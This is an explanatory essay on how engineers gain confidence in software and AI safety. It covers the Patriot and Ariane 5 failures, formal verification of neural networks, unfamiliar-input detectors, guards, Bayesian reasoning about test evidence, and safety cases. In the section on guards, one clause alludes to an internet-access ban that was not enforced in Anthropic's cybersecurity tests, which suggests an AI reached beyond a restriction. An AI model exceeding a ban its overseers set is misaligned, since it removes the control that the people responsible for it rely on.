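A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO gives these figures for the error and the resulting shift in the range gate:

| Hours since the computer was last restarted | Clock error | Shift in the range gate |
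|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres (target lost) |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO does not report how long the pre-war trials lasted, but a four-hour trial would have shifted the gate by about 27 metres, a fifth of the distance needed to lose a Scud. If testers restarted the computer before each trial, a thousand such trials would total 4,000 hours without revealing the fault. An engineer with the code could have predicted the failure by multiplying the clock's rate of error by the running time.

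Two weeks before the attack, the Army also received Israeli data that could have warned it. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time and the system lost its target at 50 per cent, so the limit was about 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other users were not running the system for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error to zero. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

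The rounding error was not enough to cause the miss by itself, the computer scientist Robert Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To track a missile, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since startup. If both pulse times are too small by the same tiny fraction, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. Skeel reports that programmers added a more accurate time conversion when they adapted the Patriot to faster missiles, but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places in the code that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled.

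An engineer who had analysed the older code could therefore have concluded, correctly, that the rounding was harmless, but the programmers' improvement made that conclusion false. Code analysis, like a test record, applies to one version of a system, and engineers have to check after each change whether the analysis still holds. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

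### A proof about two neurons

Nobody can read a large neural network's weights the way an engineer can read the Patriot's code. But the network computes its output with arithmetic, so another program can calculate limits on that output. In *formal verification*, engineers specify a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. The verifier then searches for a proof that the property holds, or for a counterexample.

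As an invented example, a tiny network reads a sensor value x between 0 and 2 and decides how far to open a valve. It has two neurons, and each outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

valve opening = a − b

The engineers require that the opening never exceeds 1.5. They could test a thousand values of x, but infinitely many would remain.

The verifier can start with *bound propagation*, which calculates the possible range of each neuron in turn. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. The opening can't be more than the largest a minus the smallest b, which is 2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines a = 2, which needs x = 2, with b = 0, which needs x to be 1 or less.

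The verifier can tighten the limit by splitting the inputs at x = 1, where b starts to rise above zero:

- If x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and the opening equals x, so it is at most 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, the opening is x − (x − 1), which is always 1.

The opening therefore never exceeds 1, and the requirement holds for every sensor value from 0 to 2. If the engineers had required an opening below 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x = 1.

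Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually by calculating tighter bounds. They track how each neuron depends on the input, which lets them rule out a and b taking their most extreme values together. If the bounds prove the property for a group of cases, the verifier doesn't have to split that group further.

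### How large a network can be

The best-known verification problems come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each network as having 300 neurons, taking five numbers about the aircraft's situation, and scoring five possible pieces of advice. Researchers wrote ten required properties. They checked four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes per problem.

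ACAS Xu is well suited to verification because its inputs have a physical meaning. Engineers can describe a range of encounters, such as every aircraft within a certain distance and angle, and prove something about the network's advice in all of them, including those nobody has flown. But the proof covers only the network. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can give the right advice for that distance and the aircraft may still collide.

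Verifiers can now handle much larger networks in some cases. Two of the competition's problem sets used image-recognition networks with about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Proofs about networks of this size are possible, because a basic verifier could already complete them for some images, which the organisers removed from the sets. However, at least some of the developers had used that basic method during training, which makes a network easier to verify. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but its inclusion does not show that the tools could solve its problems in time, since a tool that ran out of time just scored no points.

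Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because their calculations are more complicated. One problem set used image transformers with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, which were right about 60 per cent of the time on ordinary images. VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* lists a further contest for July 2026. The feasible sizes may have grown since 2025, but they would have to grow enormously to reach large language models, which have billions of parameters.

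The 2025 results also allow a small comparison between proof and sampling. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds and splits cases. It completed 1,493 proofs and found 1,082 counterexamples in the main part of the competition, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. SobolBox had 55 results that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, the most of any tool.

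Verification software can contain bugs, so one problem set consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. A tool that reports a proof of any of them probably has a fault. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. They hope future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

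### Why small pixel changes are different from fog

Many proofs about image networks start from a single photograph. They show that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, often one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, even if an attacker chooses the changes.

Fog changes the pixels much more. In a simple model, fog mixes each pixel with white:

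foggy pixel = (1 − t) × original pixel + t × 255

Here t is the thickness of the fog, from 0 to 1. At a thickness of 0.2, a dark pixel with a value of 50 becomes 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 255 = 91, a change of 41 steps. The proof covers a change of one step, so the network could give any answer to the foggy photograph without contradicting the proof.

The engineers could ask for a proof that covers every change of up to 41 steps. But those changes would include a vast number of patterns that no fog could produce, and the network would probably fail on some of them. They would do better to give the verifier the fog formula and have it check every thickness from 0 to 0.3. This is a much easier problem because only one number varies. The proof would hold for fog that follows the formula, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and glows around headlights, so someone would still have to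 compare the formula with real fog.

Verification researchers have started working on realistic changes to inputs. One competition problem set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover whatever that network can generate. Another deals with a robot's moving camera, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Kaulen and colleagues say that real-world shifts have been studied less than artificial changes to pixels.

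Proofs about text have a similar limit. One set of verification problems includes a small network that has to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Researchers collected many rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They then used verifiers to try to prove that the small network is right everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the lists for a question. A new user might choose a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, and the proof would not cover it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

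### Guaranteed Safe AI

The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal would apply proofs to far more capable systems. It has three parts: a world model that predicts an action's effects, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Before the AI acts, the verifier would have to prove that, according to the world model, the action meets the specification.

Supporters want people to be able to rely on the proof without trusting the AI. The proof would also cover untested situations if the world model included them. The verifier might only need to check the plan or program that a huge network produced, not the network itself. This already works for some tasks. For example, an ordinary program can check that an AI's delivery schedule never requires a driver to be in two places at once, even if nobody understands how the AI found the schedule. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that conventional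 software can check some AI-generated solutions.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals "speculative" and think it is currently infeasible to understand AI well enough to prevent its faults by design.

The disagreement depends largely on the world model. For a robot arm in a fenced-off cell, physics supplies much of the model, and the specification might be that the arm never leaves the cell. For an agent that sends emails, the model would have to predict how people will respond, and the specification would have to define which responses count as harm. Better proof-writing tools would make the verifier more powerful, but they would not show that the world model is accurate in unobserved conditions. If developers made the model allow for more possible responses, it would be more likely to include the true one, but the verifier could prove fewer useful actions safe. The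 proposal is therefore more convincing for narrow physical tasks than for general-purpose agents.

### Stopping when conditions are unfamiliar

Engineers can also try to prevent a system from acting in conditions for which they have no evidence. They declare an operational design domain, such as dry roads in Phoenix, and build the system to do something safe when it leaves that domain. The system then needs a way to detect that it has left.

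Hodge and colleagues show that a system can fail even inside its domain, using the example of a network that reads traffic signs in a car made for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn another European sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. If the car knows its location, a simple check can keep it out of China, but gaps in what the network has learned about European signs are harder to find.

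Developers can add a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to a safe action, such as slowing down. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but rejects more familiar ones. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

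Suppose the makers of the stop-sign camera add such a detector. With smoke in 2 per cent of use, they could previously say only that the overall failure rate was between 1.63 and 3.63 per cent. Assume that the detector misses 5 per cent of smoky images and that the car always responds safely to an alarm. Even if the camera fails on every smoky image the detector misses, smoke adds at most 5 per cent of 2 per cent, or 0.1 percentage points, to the failure rate. The overall rate is then at most 1.73 per cent, which meets a buyer's requirement of less than 2 per cent, although nobody knows how well the camera reads signs through smoke.

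A 5 per cent miss rate is far too high for stricter claims, such as a limit of one failure in a million images. Out of a million images, 20,000 would be smoky and the detector would miss 1,000 of them. If the camera failed on all 1,000, smoke alone would cause a thousand times as many failures as the limit allows.

False alarms would also be common. If the detector wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the 980,000 familiar images, it would raise 49,000 false alarms alongside 19,000 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm would still trigger the safe action. If that action were to call a person for help, the staff could be overwhelmed, as Waymo's were during the San Francisco power cut.

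Taking more images doesn't necessarily reduce the misses. Ten images taken within a second look much alike, so a detector that misses the smoke in the first will probably miss it in the rest. The chance of missing the same smoke ten times in a row would be about 1 in 10 trillion only if the misses were independent.

The detector's miss rate is itself a test result. If the makers have no pictures of smoke, they may have to measure the miss rate on snow or heavy rain, and the detector may miss smoke more often. It may also miss a change that doesn't show up in the camera's images, such as the switch from driving on the right in Calais to driving on the left in Dover.

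### Guards that need to see

A guard can limit the harm without judging whether the situation is familiar. For example, a simple program could brake whenever a driverless car gets too close to a stationary object in its path. It would use the formula:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres during a reaction time of half a second and another 40 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The guard therefore brakes if anything is within 50 metres. It doesn't have to recognise the object, so the same rule works for a horse, a sofa or something that has never appeared on a road.

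The calculation depends on road conditions. On ice, the braking rate might fall to 1 metre per second squared, and the car would need 210 metres to stop. A guard that still used the figure for dry roads would brake far too late.

The guard also has to detect obstacles. If it relies on the network that steers the car for this, it will miss any object that the network misses. A radar could measure the distance separately, but it also picks up bridges and roadside signs, and the guard would have to separate those echoes from the ones that come from obstacles in the car's path. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need a learned component of its own.

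They suggest making that component different from the main one, but different networks can still fail on the same inputs. Say the main network and the guard's network each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. If the guard's network instead misses 30 per cent of the pedestrians that the main network misses, both will miss the same pedestrian in 300 cases in a million. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night is hard for both networks to detect, just as some inputs were hard for many of the 27 programs that Knight and Leveson compared.

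Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose layers of protection. A guard that uses AI would have a simpler or different guard of its own, and the last layer would be conventional software that engineers can fully assure. That layer may be able to enforce only crude limits, such as a maximum speed, but it can do so in conditions that no network has learned to recognise.

A limit also has to be in force, unlike the ban on internet access in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. And the system needs a safe action to fall back on. A train can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash, and a rocket in flight cannot stop.

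### Ariane 5's reused software

Ariane 5 inherited guidance software from Ariane 4. Engineers had analysed that software for the kind of fault that destroyed the new rocket. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, explains why the analysis didn't help.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for operations that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They wanted to use no more than 80 per cent of the computer's capacity, so they protected only four. They left out the other three, including the one related to horizontal speed, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

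On Ariane 4, the number could not reach the limit while this part of the software was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. To take an invented figure, if the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, it would have approached 50,000 on Ariane 5.

The conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but the reasoning behind it was weak. The inquiry found no evidence that engineers had used flight-path data to analyse the unprotected variables. They had also not fully worked out what values this variable could take after lift-off. The reason for leaving it unprotected was not recorded in the code, so an engineer reusing the software on another rocket would not have learned there that the decision depended on Ariane 4's flight path. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements.

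Ariane 5 didn't need this part of the software in flight. It aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but engineers kept the feature, and with it the code that failed, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

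When the error occurred, the unit made things worse by shutting down its own processor, as its specification required. Shutting down would have been reasonable after a random hardware fault, because an identical backup unit could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. Lions notes that both units were still healthy and could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's position in the air.

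Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight signals to a real guidance unit. They ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used software models in place of the two guidance units, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with data from the actual flight, and it failed in the same way.

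The inquiry recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the limits on the equipment's use. It also recommended including the rocket's flight path in both the specifications and the test requirements.

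## How to combine test results with design evidence

A short probability calculation shows why hidden assumptions, like the one that caused the Ariane 5 failure, matter so much. It also shows how testing can reduce the doubt left by a design analysis, and how the analysis can provide some evidence about untested conditions.

### A design argument and 3,000 clean trials

Suppose engineers analyse the code of a valve controller and are 90 per cent confident that it can never open the valve too far. Assume for now that, if they are wrong, the controller opens the valve too far once in 1,000 trials. They run 3,000 trials, and the valve never opens too far.

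If the analysis is right, a clean run is certain. If it is wrong, the chance of a clean run is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. So before the trials, the chances were:

analysis right and run clean: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

analysis wrong and run clean: 0.10 × 0.0497 = 0.00497

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the chance that the analysis is wrong, now that the run has turned out clean:

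0.00497 ÷ (0.90 + 0.00497) ≈ 0.55 per cent

The trials have cut the engineers' doubt from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent.

Now suppose the controller has to work in extreme cold, which never occurred in the trials. Based on the trials alone, its failure rate in the cold could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. But if the analysis covers every reading the controller could receive in the cold, the controller can open the valve too far there only if the analysis is wrong. The chance that the analysis is wrong is at most 0.55 per cent, so the chance that the controller ever opens the valve too far in the cold is also at most 0.55 per cent, even if a wrong analysis would mean failing every time.

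The analysis may assume that the pressure sensor works, though, and ice could block the sensor. Say the engineers are 95 per cent sure that their assumptions hold in the cold. For the other 5 per cent, they have to allow for the worst, which is that the controller fails:

chance of failure ≤ 0.95 × 0.55% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.5 per cent

The limit is now ten times as high, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the assumptions. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

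| Initial confidence in the analysis | Doubt after 3,000 clean trials | Limit in the cold, if 95% sure of the assumptions | Limit in the cold, if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Another 3,000 clean trials in ordinary weather would lower the 5.5 per cent only to 5.0. Testing the sensor in a cold chamber would help much more if it made the engineers 99 per cent sure of their assumptions.

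The weak point in the calculation is the guess that a wrong analysis would cause one failure in 1,000 trials. If it would cause only one in a million, 3,000 clean trials would reduce the doubt about the analysis only from 10 per cent to 9.97. In ordinary weather this would hardly matter, because the failure would be rare. But the same mistake might cause a failure every time in the cold, so the limit there would be about 10 per cent even if the assumptions held. Clean trials support a design argument in new conditions only if a mistake in the argument would probably have shown up in the old ones.

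The approach also needs a part that someone could reasonably believe never fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a component so simple and thoroughly analysed that its makers can plausibly claim it is perfect. A guard might qualify, but a large neural network would not. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment, so even a perfect component needs a new argument when it is used in a different one.

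### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can often defend a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this target", but can rarely defend a figure for every other possible failure rate, such as the guess of one in 1,000. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. The method then finds the complete set of beliefs, consistent with those, that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

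Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They asked, as Kalra and Paddock had, how many miles the cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. This confidence might come from simulations and from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means. The assessor can't say what the death rate would be in the other 10 per cent of cases, so the method places it just above the human rate. This is the hardest assumption to rule out, because testing would soon expose a much more dangerous car, and a safer one would satisfy the claim.

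The assessor therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and needs odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. This means the odds must increase by a factor of about 2.1. A car just worse than a human driver has about a 47 per cent chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car 100 times safer would almost certainly do so. The safer car is about 2.1 times as likely to cover that distance without a death, so 69 million miles without one are enough to reach the required odds.

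| Confidence, before road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Not used (Kalra and Paddock's calculation) | 275 million |

The 95 per cent means different things in different rows. For Kalra and Paddock it is how often the method would catch an unsafe car, and for Zhao and colleagues it is how strongly the assessor should believe the claim. Design evidence that justifies the 90 per cent can still save about 200 million miles of driving, while starting from weak evidence adds about as many.

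Conservative Bayesian inference becomes much stricter once people die. To show a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a fleet would need about 5 billion miles by the classical calculation. By conservative Bayesian inference it would need 79 billion, even with the same 90 per cent confidence at the start.

### Moving to a new city or a new version

Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. The assessor has some confidence that the car will be no less safe in the new city. The same calculation applies if the software changes instead of the city.

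| Confidence that the car is no less safe after the change | Further miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure that the car is no worse in the second city than in the first, the driving required there rises by 19 million miles. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure, the second city needs more driving than the first did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong grounds for believing the car met its target in the first city, but has a weaker belief that it is no worse in the second.

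Extra clean miles in the old city reduce the number needed in the new city only up to a point, after which each one increases it. This happens because the method has to allow for a car that is almost perfect in the old city but slightly too dangerous in the new one. Such a car would drive clean miles in the old city, so as those miles add up, this possibility becomes more likely relative to the others.

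In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that stays in one city while winter turns to summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving. They treat this difference as grounds for 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They also assume 80 per cent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

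After 200 clean situations in summer, the assessor can be 84.4 per cent confident that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean situations from winter raises this confidence to 89.9 per cent. About 120 more clean situations in summer would have the same effect, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The car in this example moves to easier conditions. An assessor would find it much harder to defend 90 per cent confidence for a move from summer to winter. Even the move to summer could bring something new, such as wildfire smoke.

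A calculation can also look cautious when it isn't. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the most pessimistic starting belief depends on the claim being assessed. If an assessor works out that belief for a limit on the failure rate, then reuses it to predict a year without failures, the answer may be too optimistic.

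Treating tests as independent can have the same effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, after many clean tests, this assumption can produce the highest confidence that the assessor's beliefs allow. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can even lose confidence as clean results accumulate, because a very long clean run may be a sign that the tests are repeating one another.

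### Mistakes that both kinds of evidence share

The doubt left by tests can be multiplied by the doubt left by design analysis only if the two are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of checking whether a program contains code that it should never run. Testing leaves 5 per cent doubt, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, leaves 10 per cent. Assuming independence, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent.

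But the assessors may be only 90 per cent confident that the two methods differ enough to justify this. In that case, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 per cent by 90 per cent and get 89.5 per cent, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. This calculation is very cautious because it gives no credit if the methods overlap. Their paper also has a formula that makes no assumption about independence, which gives at least the confidence of the stronger method, 95 per cent. So the second method might reduce the doubt tenfold or add nothing, depending on how independent the assessors judge the two methods to be.

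Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, show how test results and design evidence can share a mistake. They combined a clean test record with a proof that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof is about the wrong behaviour, and the oracle that decides whether each test passes may be wrong in the same way. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been.

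In other examples, a successful proof lowered overall confidence. This could happen if an assessor suspects that the program was easy to verify because its specification left something out. That suspicion would also be a reason to trust the tests less. Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

### A safety case for one claim

Large organisations often split this work between teams. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense, describes a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Neither considers whether someone could make the robot move dangerously with a misleading pattern or a false sensor signal.

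A safety case puts all the evidence under one claim and explains how each piece supports it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after major accidents of their own. Regulators in these industries set goals, and companies have to show how they meet them.

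Suppose the claim is that a driverless car, travelling on dry freeways at up to 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), stops before a lane closed with cones in at least 999 of 1,000 approaches. The argument is that the car will stop in time if it detects the cones early enough, its software always commands a stop, and its brakes are powerful enough.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Kind | Assumption | Field indicator that it has broken |
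|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the first cone at least 100 metres away | 3,000 approaches without a late detection | Effects | Closures in use look like those in the tests | A detection at less than 100 metres |
| It then always decides to stop | Code analysis showing that no other goal can override the stop | Design | The car runs the version that engineers analysed | A car that detects the cones in time but drives on |
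| It can stop within 100 metres | A calculated stopping distance of 75 metres, with brake tests | Design, with tests to confirm it | The brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared | Weaker braking than this |
| Nothing else leads the car into a closed lane | A review of possible causes | Design | The review missed nothing | An entry that the other rows don't explain |

Setting out the case shows where it is weak. With no late detections in 3,000 approaches, the zero-failure bound puts the rate of late detections at no more than about one in 1,000, which is the entire failure rate the claim allows. The other parts must therefore add almost no failures.

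The table also shows why the claim is limited to dry conditions. If rain cut the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the car would need about 117 metres to stop. Only tests support the detection row, so it doesn't cover a lane that police have closed with a parked car and no cones. The company could leave such closures out of the claim and keep its cars away from them, test them, or find a separate source of information, such as a list of planned roadworks.

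Analysing one part would not be enough, since Waymo's spring incidents had causes in both detection and decision-making.

### Indicators that an assumption has broken

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes field indicators from ordinary performance measures. For a system that detects people, a performance measure might be the share of people it finds. A field indicator, which the paper calls a safety performance indicator, checks whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, it could raise an alarm if the system misses a person in more than five successive frames. Engineers would then look for the cause and update the system, if possible before anyone gets hurt.

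A system that fails to detect a person can't report the miss, so somebody else has to know that the person was there. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss this problem for a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. If the monitor lets the car continue, later sensor data can show whether that was safe. If it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

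The level of detail in the log matters too. In an example from the same paper, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would hide the difference. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the closed-lane claim, the company should record whether the car entered the lane, how far away each detection happened, and what the car did next.

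### Safety cases for AI models

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why conventional safety cases fit language models badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. A supplier may also change the model without warning, so a company that builds a product on it can't be sure it is still using the version it assessed.

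Lee and colleagues respond with templates for different kinds of claim, argument and evidence. Among their evidence types, empirical results and field data are effects evidence, while formal proofs and knowledge of a model's mechanisms are design-property evidence. They also want software to update a safety case whenever new test or monitoring results arrive.

The BIG argument from the University of York starts with the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has four linked parts:

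- an ethical argument about trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy
- a safety argument for the complete system, including its human operators
- an argument for any AI model trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians
- an argument for any general-purpose model the system uses

In one of York's examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors identify a danger that it might suggest a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's pressure is already high. Developers then penalise the model for this during training. The safety case links the penalty to the danger, so a reviewer can check that the technical work addresses the medical problem.

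York's approach is better suited to finding conditions that the tests left out, because it begins with where people will use the system. Lee and colleagues say more about keeping a case current when the model changes. But a template can only provide a space for knowledge of a model's mechanisms, and developers still have little such knowledge about large language models. Even if they fill in every other space, their case may still consist mainly of test results.

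### Standards that call for both kinds of evidence

Several vehicle standards already call for more than test results. Salako and Muhammad describe how they fit together. ISO 26262 covers dangers from faulty electronics and software. It requires engineers to specify safety requirements as well as verify and test the software. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a sensor can't detect its surroundings well enough. It calls for design measures, verification and testing, and further work once the vehicles are in use. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

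UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out how to examine the evidence for a safety claim. According to Locherer and colleagues, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both require a structured assurance argument, also called a safety case. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that UL 4600 explicitly encourages using operating experience as evidence.

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but some legal rules take a similar approach. California now requires a safety case for driverless cars. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with track and road tests.

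From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning. Locherer and colleagues report that these bodies do not yet have an accepted, systematic way to do this. They propose using an assurance argument, because an assessor can examine its claims and evidence one by one without testing the whole system again.

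### Can a safety case become paperwork?

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to examine its design. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for more than 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, and it ended up relying on the flying record.

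Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, accept that this can happen. They also acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because the idea seems sensible. Habli and colleagues reply that the main benefit comes from continually questioning a system's safety, and that the written report only records this questioning.

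That reply depends on somebody asking hard questions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends giving the job to challengers inside and outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. This should make it harder to defend a decision managers have already made, if the challengers can see the evidence and delay a release. In the Nimrod case, an obvious question would have been which fire risks 30 years of flying could have revealed.

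### Who decides what is safe enough?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have adopted terms such as "safety case" with revised definitions that "hollow out" the methods behind them.

In conventional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. For instance, the strictest level in a common industrial scheme allows a safety system to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers make claims such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining that phrase or giving a number. They also criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to help set a target, when the target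 should come first. They reject claims that a model is safe in general, because safety depends on where and how people use it.

The criticism is strong when a developer makes a claim without stating a failure rate or any conditions, since nobody could say what evidence would prove the claim wrong, but it is weaker against a safety case that states both. The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe every use in advance, but it can list its assumptions about use, and each customer can check them as part of a safety case for its own product. York's BIG argument works this way. The argument doesn't settle who should choose the acceptable level of risk, which Khlaaf and Myers West think should be decided democratically.

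### Confidence figures are judgements

The 90 and 95 per cent in the valve example are opinions. The engineers could have said 80, and no measurement would have contradicted them. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible results. With one method, confidence that a list of dangers was complete fell from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 89 per cent to 86.

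Bloomfield and Rushby reply that, before calculating anything, assessors should check whether the argument is logically sound and reject any with such a weak part. Their own method multiplies by confidence in the list, so in this example it would give 76.5 per cent at first and then 0.009 per cent.

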